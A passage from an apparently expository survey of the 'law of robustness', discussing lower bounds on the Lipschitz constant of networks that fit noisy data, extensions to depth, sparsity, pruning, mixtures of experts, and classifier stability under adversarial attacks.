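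3. There are 2^(2^d) ways to assign signs to the cells. Different cells are at least 1/(50d^(3/2)) apart, so by Kirszbraun's theorem each assignment extends to a function on the whole sphere with L at most 100d^(3/2).
4. Write each of these functions as a small two-layer network with its own activation. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem makes this possible, because it builds any continuous function of d variables out of sums and continuous functions of one variable.
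5. Place all these activations side by side on distant stretches of the number line, so that one activation contains them all, and use fixed offsets to send inputs to the right stretch. The output weights depend on a single parameter a, and setting a = ℓ switches on the ℓ-th function and switches off the others.

If the function does no better than guessing on the remaining quarter of the points, the training error is about 0.5, half the noise level. With p = 1, the law would require L to be of order √(nd), which grows exponentially with d when n is close to 2^d/100. In the construction, L is only a multiple of d^(3/2). In 100 dimensions this L is at most 100,000, which is less than √(nd) once there are more than 100 million points.

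The activation is artificial because it already encodes a fit to every possible labelling. A trained network would have to store that information in its weights, so the parameter count would reflect it. The activation also changes with d, and Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to describe it explicitly. They leave open whether ReLU networks allow anything similar.

### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

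Conjecture 1 puts no limit on the weights, so the general theorem does not settle it. Shmalo's theorem of July 2026 does so for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation, up to one logarithm. For points on the sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian points with variance 1/d, every two-layer network with m ReLU neurons that fits at least ε below the noise level has, with high probability,

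$$L\;\ge\;c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\log(Cmnd/\varepsilon)}}.$$

An activation with r linear pieces counts as r − 1 ReLU neurons.

A grid on the weights is useless here, since an unlimited range needs infinitely many grid points. Large weights also need not make a function steep, because neurons can cancel. Shmalo therefore describes a network by the kinks in its function. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and slopes on the other, and the kink is where the two sides meet. For inputs in a ball, the proof runs as follows:

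1. Rewrite each neuron as α·ReLU(u·x − t), where u has length 1. The coefficient α is then the change of slope at the kink.
2. Neurons whose kinks miss the ball are linear or zero inside it, so move them into one linear term. Merge neurons that share a hyperplane by adding their coefficients. Neurons that cancel completely merge into a coefficient of zero and disappear, however large their weights. What remains is

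$$f(x)=v\cdot x+c+\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x-t_j),$$

with a different hyperplane for every j.

3. Pick a point on the j-th hyperplane that lies on none of the others. One exists because the other hyperplanes meet this one only in sets of lower dimension, and finitely many of those cannot cover it.
4. Near this point, all the other neurons are linear. Crossing the hyperplane at a right angle therefore changes the slope of f by exactly $\alpha_j$. Both slopes lie between −L and L, so $|\alpha_j|\le 2L$.
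5. The linear term obeys similar limits. All the numbers in the new description now lie in a bounded set that depends on L, m and d but not on the original weights. A grid on this set gives a finite list of functions that covers every network with Lipschitz constant at most L, and the logarithm of its length is of order md, times a logarithmic factor.

The rest of the proof follows that of the general theorem. Isoperimetry bounds the probability of a fit by exp(−nd/L²), up to constants, and equating nd/L² with md gives L of about √(n/m).

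Large coefficients of opposite sign on two nearly coincident hyperplanes still make L large. If the coefficients are +10,000 and −10,000, the neurons nearly cancel outside the thin gap between the hyperplanes, but inside it the slope is about 10,000. Baum's slabs are steep for the same reason. Shmalo planted such pairs in random networks and found no coefficient above 2L in any of 27 trials.

The number of neurons affects the bound only through the number of distinct kinks in the network's function. If a network has a million neurons but its function has 100 kinks, it obeys the bound for 100 neurons.

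#### Where the argument stops

On a circle, step 3 fails. A line meets the circle in at most two points, and other lines can pass through each of them. Suppose four points A, B, C and D lie on the circle, with A close to B and C close to D, and the lines AD, BD, BC and AC carry kinks of alternating sign. Each point then lies on one line with a positive coefficient and one with a negative coefficient, and every change of slope cancels. The coefficients can be arbitrarily large compared with L. The proof therefore fails on a circle, but this is not a counterexample to the law, because an exact fit to many random points on a circle is steep anyway.

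Smooth activations have no kinks to count. With a smooth ψ, the two neurons in

$$\frac{\psi(u\cdot x+\eta)-\psi(u\cdot x)}{\eta}$$

have coefficients of ±1/η, which grow without limit as η shrinks, while the function itself settles down to ψ′(u·x). For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo can prove the conjectured rate only for very small networks. An exact fit with one neuron has L of at least order √n, without any logarithm, if n is sufficiently large compared with d. The proof uses crowding. A network with m neurons and a linear term depends on only m + 1 numbers computed from each input, and when m is small, many points with opposite labels nearly agree in all of them. There are similar results for two and three neurons, but the method breaks down at moderate widths.

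Nobody knows whether the logarithm is necessary. In the running example, the conjectured floor for 1,000 neurons is 3.2. The logarithm is about 21, which lowers the floor to 0.7 before accounting for constants. That floor is uninformative, because every exact fit has L of at least 1. When n is well above md², Shmalo can replace log(mnd) with log(md). Removing the remaining logarithm for widths just below n reduces to proving one estimate, which is still unproved.

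### Depth

In a deep network, a change to one weight passes through all the later layers, and each of them can amplify it. For D layers, J can therefore grow like a D-th power, and its logarithm grows in proportion to D. Bubeck and Sellke obtain

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}.$$

At face value, this favours depth over width. With 100,000 parameters in the running example, the floor is about 3.2 if one ignores depth and about 1 with ten layers.

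The factor D comes from a worst case in which every layer amplifies strongly. Let B be the product of the layers' spectral norms, with norms below 1 counted as 1. For networks with B at most some limit $\bar B$, the bound improves to

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log \bar B}}.$$

In a network of 100 layers, log B is 69 if each layer has norm 2, so depth still counts almost in full, but log B is only 4.9 if each layer has norm 1.05. Many training methods keep B small to stop gradients from exploding. B is also an upper bound on L, so a very deep network whose L matched the weaker lower bound would need a B exponentially larger than L. Bubeck and Sellke know of no such network, and I would not read the factor D as a reason to build deeper networks.

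Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, give depth a much larger role. They derive lower bounds on L from the Rademacher complexity of networks with bounded weights. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most V, their bound for D layers is

$$L\;\ge\;\frac{c\sqrt n}{(2V)^D},$$

and they conclude that a constant L takes at least about log n layers. For two-layer networks in which the length of the output weight vector times the length of any $w_j$ is at most A, they obtain L ≥ (c/A)√(n/m), and present it as Conjecture 1 for bounded weights.

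Neither bound can exceed a constant when a fit exists. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had already shown that a two-layer network without offsets fits random labels only if its total weight $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ is at least of order √n. This total is at most A√m, so A is at least of order √(n/m), and the factor 1/A cancels the growth of √(n/m). The deep version has the same problem, because a family can fit random labels only if its Rademacher complexity is at least some constant, and Husain and Balle's lower bound is a constant divided by that complexity. The log n layers are therefore needed to fit the data at all with such small weights, whether or not the fit is smooth. With V = 1, for example, L is at most 1 at any depth, and no such network fits the running example.

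### Shared weights and idle weights

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A 3 × 3 filter on an image of 100 × 100 pixels has nine weights and uses each of them about 10,000 times. Bubeck and Sellke count these as nine parameters, because all the copies of a weight change together and the family can vary in only nine directions. Changing one weight affects the output through 10,000 connections, which can make J 10,000 times larger, but this adds only 9.2 to the logarithm. Therefore only the free weights lower the network's floor on L, however many connections share them.

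Shmalo's theorem also covers convolutional networks with one hidden layer, by counting kinks. With ReLU, F filters at S positions produce up to FS distinct kinks, and the proof treats each kink as having d free weights. If the network has a separate output weight for every filter and position, it has roughly FS parameters. The kink count then gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that is weaker than the parameter-count bound by a factor of about √d, but holds for weights of any size.

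In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to one or a few of E subnetworks, so most of the parameters are idle on any given input. The law's p includes them all. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, asked whether parameters that add no computation still improve robustness. Their simplest model has linear experts and a fixed assignment of data to experts. If the data of different experts lie in perpendicular subspaces, the best single linear function has the weight vector

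$$w=w_1+\dots+w_E,\qquad \|w\|^2=\|w_1\|^2+\dots+\|w_E\|^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight vector of expert i. If the experts are equally steep, each is less steep than the single function by a factor of √E. This is the rate in the law, since E linear experts have E times as many parameters as one.

The router can undo the gain, because near an input where two experts have equal weight, a small change shifts the output from one towards the other, and the slope is large if the experts disagree there. When the router picks only one expert, the output can jump, which makes L infinite. Still, on ImageNet, Puigcerver and colleagues found mixtures more robust than ordinary networks that need the same amount of computation, both with and without adversarial training. Attacks often caused the router to choose a different expert, but the mixtures remained at least as robust as the ordinary networks,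 which suggests that the experts overlap considerably in what they compute. Because the comparison holds computation fixed, it supports the idea that idle parameters help. Testing whether they help as much as active ones would require comparing networks with the same total number of parameters.

### Sparse and distilled networks

Suppose that only s of a network's p weights are different from zero, and that training may choose which ones. There are at most p^s ways to choose their positions, which adds s·log p to the logarithm of the covering number. Bubeck and Sellke obtain

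$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s\,\log p}}.$$

So the number of nonzero weights replaces p, and the size of the original network survives only in a logarithm.

The law also applies to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Imitating a smooth network doesn't exempt the small one, because the law covers every function that the small network can represent, however training finds it. Even if the small network counts as a sparse version of the large one, the large network's number of weights, p, matters only through log p, which merely doubles when p grows from a million to a trillion. The large network would have to be exponentially large to make a difference. This all assumes that the small network still fits the noise.

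#### Information in the pruning mask

Pruning sets most of a network's weights to zero, and the pattern of zeros is called the mask. Iterative magnitude pruning trains the network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their initial values and repeats. The result is a sparse network, called a lottery ticket, that could have been trained to full accuracy from the start. Attempts to find such masks without first training the large network have mostly failed.

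Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, explain the failure with a version of the law in which the mask itself counts. They replace p with an effective parameter count,

$$p_{\text{eff}}=I(\text{mask};\text{data})+\mathbb{E}[s]\cdot\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{60WJ}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The first term is the mutual information between the mask and the data, in bits. It is zero if the mask is chosen without looking at the data. Trying every mask and keeping the best one doesn't get around the law, because the search puts information about the data into the mask.

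The proof keeps the first half of the original argument, in which a fit below the noise level must correlate with the noise. It replaces the sum over all functions with a result from information theory that bounds this correlation by how much information the chosen function contains about the data. The theorem is weaker because it covers the output of only one training method at a time and because its lower bound on L contains a factor of √δ. Requiring 99 percent certainty (δ = 0.01) therefore makes the bound about ten times smaller.

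The table shows how much a mask can add. It assumes a network with a million weights and a logarithm equal to 20, or 29 bits per weight, as in the earlier example with explicit constants. The last two columns give the factor by which pruning raises the lower bound on L.

| Weights kept | Most the mask can add, per kept weight | Mask independent of the data | Mask with the most information |
|---|---|---|---|
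| 50% | 2.0 bits | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 5% | 5.7 bits | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 11.4 bits | 32 | 27 |

The two lower bounds are close at every sparsity, so the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a large difference between pruning before and after training. The mask would matter more if trained weights held far fewer than 29 bits each, which is plausible because that figure comes from a worst-case count.

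Kumar and colleagues pruned small networks to the same sparsity by several methods and measured how much noisy data each could memorize. Masks found by training the full network allowed more memorization than masks chosen at initialization on 30 random points in 30 dimensions with coin-toss labels, on noisy images of clothing and on a noisy version of CIFAR-10. In a network with 21 parameters and six data points, they could estimate the information in the mask directly, and masks found through training contained more of it. They did not measure L or accuracy under attack, so the results support the effective parameter count as a measure of capacity, but its link to smoothness rests on the theorem. They note that large language models are trained on each piece of text only once and do not fit the noise, so the theorem does not cover them.

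#### Pruning robust networks

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods for making a network sparse while keeping it robust. Nearly all use adversarial training before, during or after pruning. Piras and colleagues consider pruning a network while keeping it robust harder than ordinary pruning, because a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes and a sparse network has fewer parameters to represent it.

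A count of nonzero weights can be misleading. The RST method, for example, leaves the weights at their random initial values and searches only for a mask that makes the network robust. Everything the network learns from the data is therefore in the mask, not in the values of the surviving weights.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that pruning in many rounds works because each round of training adds information that the mask can encode. However, several papers in the survey found almost no difference between pruning in one step and in rounds for robust networks.

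Much of the evidence that pruned networks stay robust is weak. Only nine of the 26 methods had been tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The other 17 relied mainly on projected gradient descent, which can miss adversarial examples when its settings are poor. Three of the evaluations used fewer than ten steps. Accuracies reported under such attacks are upper limits on the true robust accuracies. For this reason, Piras and colleagues set up a common benchmark, mainly with two standard networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

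Even reliable tests of this kind would provide little evidence about the threshold of nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million by raw pixel count. ResNet-18, one of the two networks in the benchmark, has about 11 million parameters before any pruning, so it starts below that threshold. The relevant threshold depends on the effective dimension of the images, which is unknown.

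## Other measures of smoothness: average gradients and distance to the decision boundary

All the bounds so far concern the Lipschitz constant L. A large L does not rule out robustness, which depends on how far an attacker has to move a real input to change its predicted label.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with the label +1 for those between 0.5 and 1 and −1 for those between −1 and −0.5. Let f be −1 below −0.001 and +1 above 0.001, with a straight line in between. Then L is 1,000, so the guarantee covers only changes of up to 1/L = 0.001, even though an input must move by at least 0.5 before its predicted label flips. Dohmatob makes the same objection for functions on the sphere, which can be arbitrarily steep on a set of inputs with arbitrarily small probability and constant everywhere else.

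Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj suggested measuring L only over the region where one expects to make predictions. In the example, this lowers L from 1,000 to 2, because the closest inputs with opposite labels are 1 apart and their outputs differ by 2. The law of robustness also holds for this restricted L, so making f steep only where no input can fall does not avoid the lower bound. By the extension theorem, there is a function that equals f on the region and is no steeper outside it than f is inside, and isoperimetry applies to that function.

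The restriction doesn't help when inputs can fall anywhere, as in the running example. There, f can equal the label $y_i$ within 0.4 of each training point $x_i$ and drop to zero over the next 0.001. The training points are about 1 apart or more, so these regions don't overlap. L is again 1,000, yet moving any training point by up to 0.4 doesn't change f's output. The law implies that a small model must be steep somewhere on the sphere, but not necessarily near the training points.

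### Average slopes

An average over inputs gives little weight to steep places that data rarely reach, so Dohmatob proposes measuring robustness by the square root of the mean squared gradient. When any kind of function is allowed, this measure is too weak, because functions that fit the data, such as the network of caps, can have an exponentially small average. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that the law has to use the maximum slope.

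Small models can also have a tiny average gradient. Suppose a model uses only three coordinates of each input and has a bump centred on each training point that falls from 1 to 0 within a distance s. This takes 4n numbers, or 40,000 in the running example, which is 4 percent of nd. Each bump has slope 1/s and contains a share of the inputs proportional to s³, so it adds an amount proportional to s³/s² = s to the mean squared gradient. Shrinking s brings the average as close to zero as one likes. With s = 10⁻⁹, the model fits all 10,000 labels and the average is below 0.003, but L is a billion, and changing the input by 10⁻⁹ is enough to bring the output at any training point to zero.

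In more restricted models, memorizing noisy labels does force the average gradient to be large. Dohmatob studies two simplified versions of two-layer networks. In a random features model, the input weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. A neural tangent model is the network's linear approximation around random initial weights. Dohmatob's bounds cover weighted sums of n basic functions, one for each data point, which include the least-squares fit. If the number of neurons m is proportional to d, the root mean squared gradient of such a fit to noisy labels is at least of order √n for random features and √(n/m) for neural tangent models. The second rate matches Conjecture 1. These functions do not include narrow isolated bumps, so the size of the average gradient depends on which fits a training method can reach.

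### The Barron norm

Two-layer networks have another natural measure of smoothness. The total weight of a network is

$$\sum_{j=1}^m |a_j|\sqrt{\|w_j\|^2+b_j^2},$$

and the Barron norm of a function is, roughly, the smallest total weight of any two-layer network that computes it, however wide. With this measure, the trade-off between size and smoothness disappears. Fitting random ±1 labels takes a total weight of order √n at any width, the fact behind the 2020 bound on ‖a‖‖W‖. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues show that this holds even for a fit that leaves half of the squared error.

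They also build a network that comes close to this minimum with almost the fewest possible neurons. They add a few neurons at a time, each group fitting part of the remaining error. For well-spread points on the sphere, about n/(dε) neurons bring the average squared error below ε (with each error capped at 1), and the total weight is of order √n. Both figures omit logarithmic factors. Baum's network has a similar number of neurons, but its total weight is at least of order n²/√d, which is 10 million in the running example, compared with √n = 100.

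A small Barron norm is not the same as a small L. The total weight is an upper bound on L, but a weight of 100 guarantees only that L is at most 100. The network of caps has an L of at most 10 but a total weight of about 134,000. Bubeck and Sellke leave open which notions of smoothness trade off against size.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Slopes are a particularly poor measure for classifiers. A two-class classifier computes a score g(x) and outputs its sign. Dividing the score by 1,000 also divides L by 1,000, but it doesn't change the predictions or how far an attacker has to move an input to change its prediction. This rescaling isn't possible in the original law, because the output has to be close to labels of size 1.

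von Berg and colleagues therefore use class stability, the measure from their experiment on Gaussian inputs. For a classifier f with outputs ±1, this average distance to the other label is

$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\inf\{\|x-z\| : f(z)\neq f(x)\},$$

Their theorem covers a finite family of classifiers and uses p for the logarithm of their number, which must be at least n. Let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in the family achieves. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c and n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose training error rate is at most R* − ε has

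$$S(f)<\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where K is an unspecified constant. The second term is only of order 1/√d, so stability of order 1 requires p to be at least of order nd. R* can be positive even when the labels have no noise, if no classifier in the family captures the true pattern. The theorem therefore covers some noiseless data that the original law leaves out.

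The proof replaces each classifier with its signed distance function, which is the distance to the other class, with a minus sign where the label is −1. This function has Lipschitz constant L = 1 and average absolute value S. Dividing it by S gives a function with average absolute value 1 and Lipschitz constant 1/S, so 1/S replaces L in the original argument.

The rate √(p/(nd)) assumes that the set of inputs labelled +1 is closed and that a path connects any two inputs. Without these conditions, von Berg and colleagues prove only the weaker rate p/(n√d), which Peter cites as the counterpart of the law for classifiers. The weaker rate would allow constant stability with n√d parameters, or 100,000 in the running example instead of a million. The conditions appear unnecessary. If x and x′ have different labels, each is within ‖x − x′‖ of the other class, so their signed distances differ by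 at most 2‖x − x′‖. This bound holds for any classifier on any set of inputs, and using it in the proof weakens the result by only a constant factor.

Under isoperimetry, a classifier whose class stability S is far above 1/√d must give almost all inputs the same label, because the signed distance to the decision boundary varies by only about 1/√d around its average. In the running example, take the classifier that outputs −1 only within a tiny distance of the roughly 5,000 training points with that label, and +1 everywhere else. It fits all the labels, and its S is about 1.1, the typical distance from a random input to the nearest of those points. But a tiny perturbation can change its output on any training point labelled −1. S is more informative if the classes form separate clusters, because a classifier can then have a high S without giving almost all inputs the same label. Von Berg and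 colleagues note that their results extend to such mixtures.

#### Continuous families of classifiers

For a finite family, the proof can add up each classifier's probability of fitting the data. If the family has real parameters, the proof must first round them, but a tiny change in a parameter can flip every predicted label. For example, von Berg and colleagues consider the scores w·tanh(x). Changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 barely changes the score, but it reverses the prediction at every x except zero.

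To exclude such cases, they require scores that are far from zero on average and divide the average by the slope:

$$\bar S^*(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}|g(x)|}{L(g)}.$$

They call this ratio normalized co-stability. Rescaling the score doesn't change it, and it is at most S, because moving an input x by less than |g(x)|/L(g) can't change the sign of g. For families with p real parameters of bounded size, the ratio satisfies the same kind of bound as S, with an extra logarithmic factor.

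The bound on this ratio is less informative than the bound on S. The steep function at the start has a normalized co-stability of 1/1,000 = 0.001. The score g(x) = x gives exactly the same classifier, but if the inputs are spread evenly, its normalized co-stability is 0.75, which is also the true average distance to the boundary. A low value can therefore result from the choice of score, so, like a large L, it doesn't show that the classifier is fragile.

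The finite theorem is enough for networks on actual computers. If a network stores p parameters as 32-bit numbers, it belongs to a family of at most 2^(32p) classifiers, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22p. The bound on S therefore applies with a factor of √22 ≈ 4.7 and no condition on slopes or weight sizes. It also covers networks with abrupt activations, which have no finite L.

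### Experiments on class stability

von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 2,048 neurons. They also trained convolutional networks up to width 1,024 on CIFAR-10, and networks whose neurons switch abruptly from 0 to 1 on MNIST. Training continued until the networks classified at least 99 percent of the training images correctly. They excluded the eight-layer network of width 128 on CIFAR-10, which had not reached this level after 400 epochs (passes through the data). To estimate S, they ran several attacks on the test images and recorded the shortest successful change.

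Class stability generally rose with width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar pattern. In the eight-layer networks on MNIST, however, stability at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to training time, because the narrowest networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99 percent and the widest only two. Further training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the margins after the predictions are correct. When all networks trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width throughout. But this comparison favours the wide networks, which trained for about five epochs after fitting the data, while the narrowest had only just fitted it.

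The measured distances also depend on how well the attacks work. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because a better attack might find a closer point. When no attack succeeded, von Berg and colleagues recorded the largest distance they tried, 2.0, and they describe the resulting averages as conservative lower bounds. But the averages could be too high, since successful attacks can overestimate the distance and a failed attack doesn't prove that the real distance is above 2.0. The failures occurred mainly in the largest networks, which could mean that these networks are more stable or that the attacks work less well against them.

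Even with exact distances, the experiments could not show that stability requires many parameters. The theorem gives an upper limit on S, and a network can be far below it. The eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 that reached 99 percent have between about 1.2 million and 36 million parameters, and the limit rises by a factor of about five over that range, ignoring constants. A rise in measured stability is compatible with the higher limit, but it could also come from the training method. It is also unclear whether the theorem applies, because R* is unknown. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50 percent, but R* refers to the best possible weights, which could do much better than the weights found in training.

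The low accuracy also means that about half of the test images had a stable but wrong label. Class stability does not depend on whether the label is correct, and a constant classifier would be perfectly stable.

### Errors on new inputs under attack

Robust test error is the probability that an attacker who can move a new input by a limited distance can make the classifier wrong. Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between this error and the law open, but in discussing experiments they assumed that a small robust test error should imply a small training error and a small L. The steep function at the start of this section has zero robust test error for changes below 0.5, although its L is 1,000. The assumption about training error can fail too. If annotators flip some labels at random, a classifier that ignores the flips can be correct about the true classes everywhere, even under attack,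 while its training error stays at the noise level, so the law doesn't apply to it.

Low robust test error alone can't require nd parameters, because it depends on the classifier and the distribution of inputs, not on the number of training points. If a classifier with 100 parameters resists attacks on new inputs, it still does so after someone collects a billion more examples, even though nd has grown. The number n matters only when the model also has to fit the noise in each training label.

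Fitting label noise can itself make a low robust test error impossible at any model size. The theorem by Paleka and Sanyal needs an unrealistic amount of data to cover all inputs, but they point out that it also works for a dense part of the data. Suppose 10 percent of inputs lie within a single ball whose radius is half the attack distance, and 5 percent of labels are flipped. Then about 8,500 data points are enough to guarantee, with 99 percent probability, that every classifier that fits all the labels has adversarial examples for at least 2.5 percent of new inputs.

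Even without noise, low robust test error can require far more than nd parameters. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) considers two classes at least a fixed distance apart. A ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can resist attacks on all n training points. But low robust test error may require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a hyperplane separates the classes.

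This can happen when the data start as a grid of exponentially many points on a hyperplane, with a fixed gap between neighbours, and each point is moved slightly up or down according to its label. The hyperplane then separates the classes. But an attacker can move each point back onto the hyperplane, so a robust classifier has to give the correct label at every original grid point. With K grid points there are 2^K possible labelings, and a network with few parameters can't produce them all. For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove that exp(O(k)) parameters are enough and that some cases need exponentially many in k. These lower bounds are for worst cases, and real classes may have much simpler boundaries.

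#### From training error to test error

More and colleagues derive their lower bound on L, of order n^(1/d), from the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data, both measured under attack. The largest squared error within a distance ρ of an input occurs where f takes either its highest or its lowest value in that region. Both values vary with the input no more steeply than f does. The class of worst-case errors is therefore at most a constant factor more complex than the class of functions with Lipschitz constant L, so the bound on L has the same order as without attacks.

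For their local result, they consider only functions whose squared worst-case error on new data averages at most r. With D for the diameter of the input region and constants that depend on d left out, the bound is

$$L\gtrsim\frac{\Delta}{\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+D\,n^{-1/d}+\rho\sqrt{\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\varepsilon-n^{-1/d}-\sqrt{r/n},$$

provided that Δ is positive. For exact fits to coin-toss labels, this bound stops growing at about 1/ρ, however large n is.

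More and colleagues suggest that attacks start to affect the required L when we consider only functions that training might reach. The formula supports this only weakly. A larger ρ only lowers the bound, and the global bound of $n^{1/d}$ still applies to the same functions, so the local result doesn't require any of them to be steeper. The restriction to low errors also excludes little when labels are noisy. The average error on new data is at least σ², so r must be at least σ⁴, which is 1 for coin tosses. In the running example, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.91, so Δ is at most 0.08 even before the constants are included.

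Like the global bound, the local one doesn't involve the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that this number would enter only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Adding that assumption takes little extra work, because the highest and lowest values near an input depend on the same p parameters as f and are just as smooth. Bubeck and Sellke's generalization argument then applies to them as well, and up to logarithms and a term of order 1/√n it gives

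$$\text{attacked error on new data}-\text{attacked training error}\;\lesssim\;L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

As in the case without attacks, this bound is useful only for smooth models with far fewer than nd parameters.
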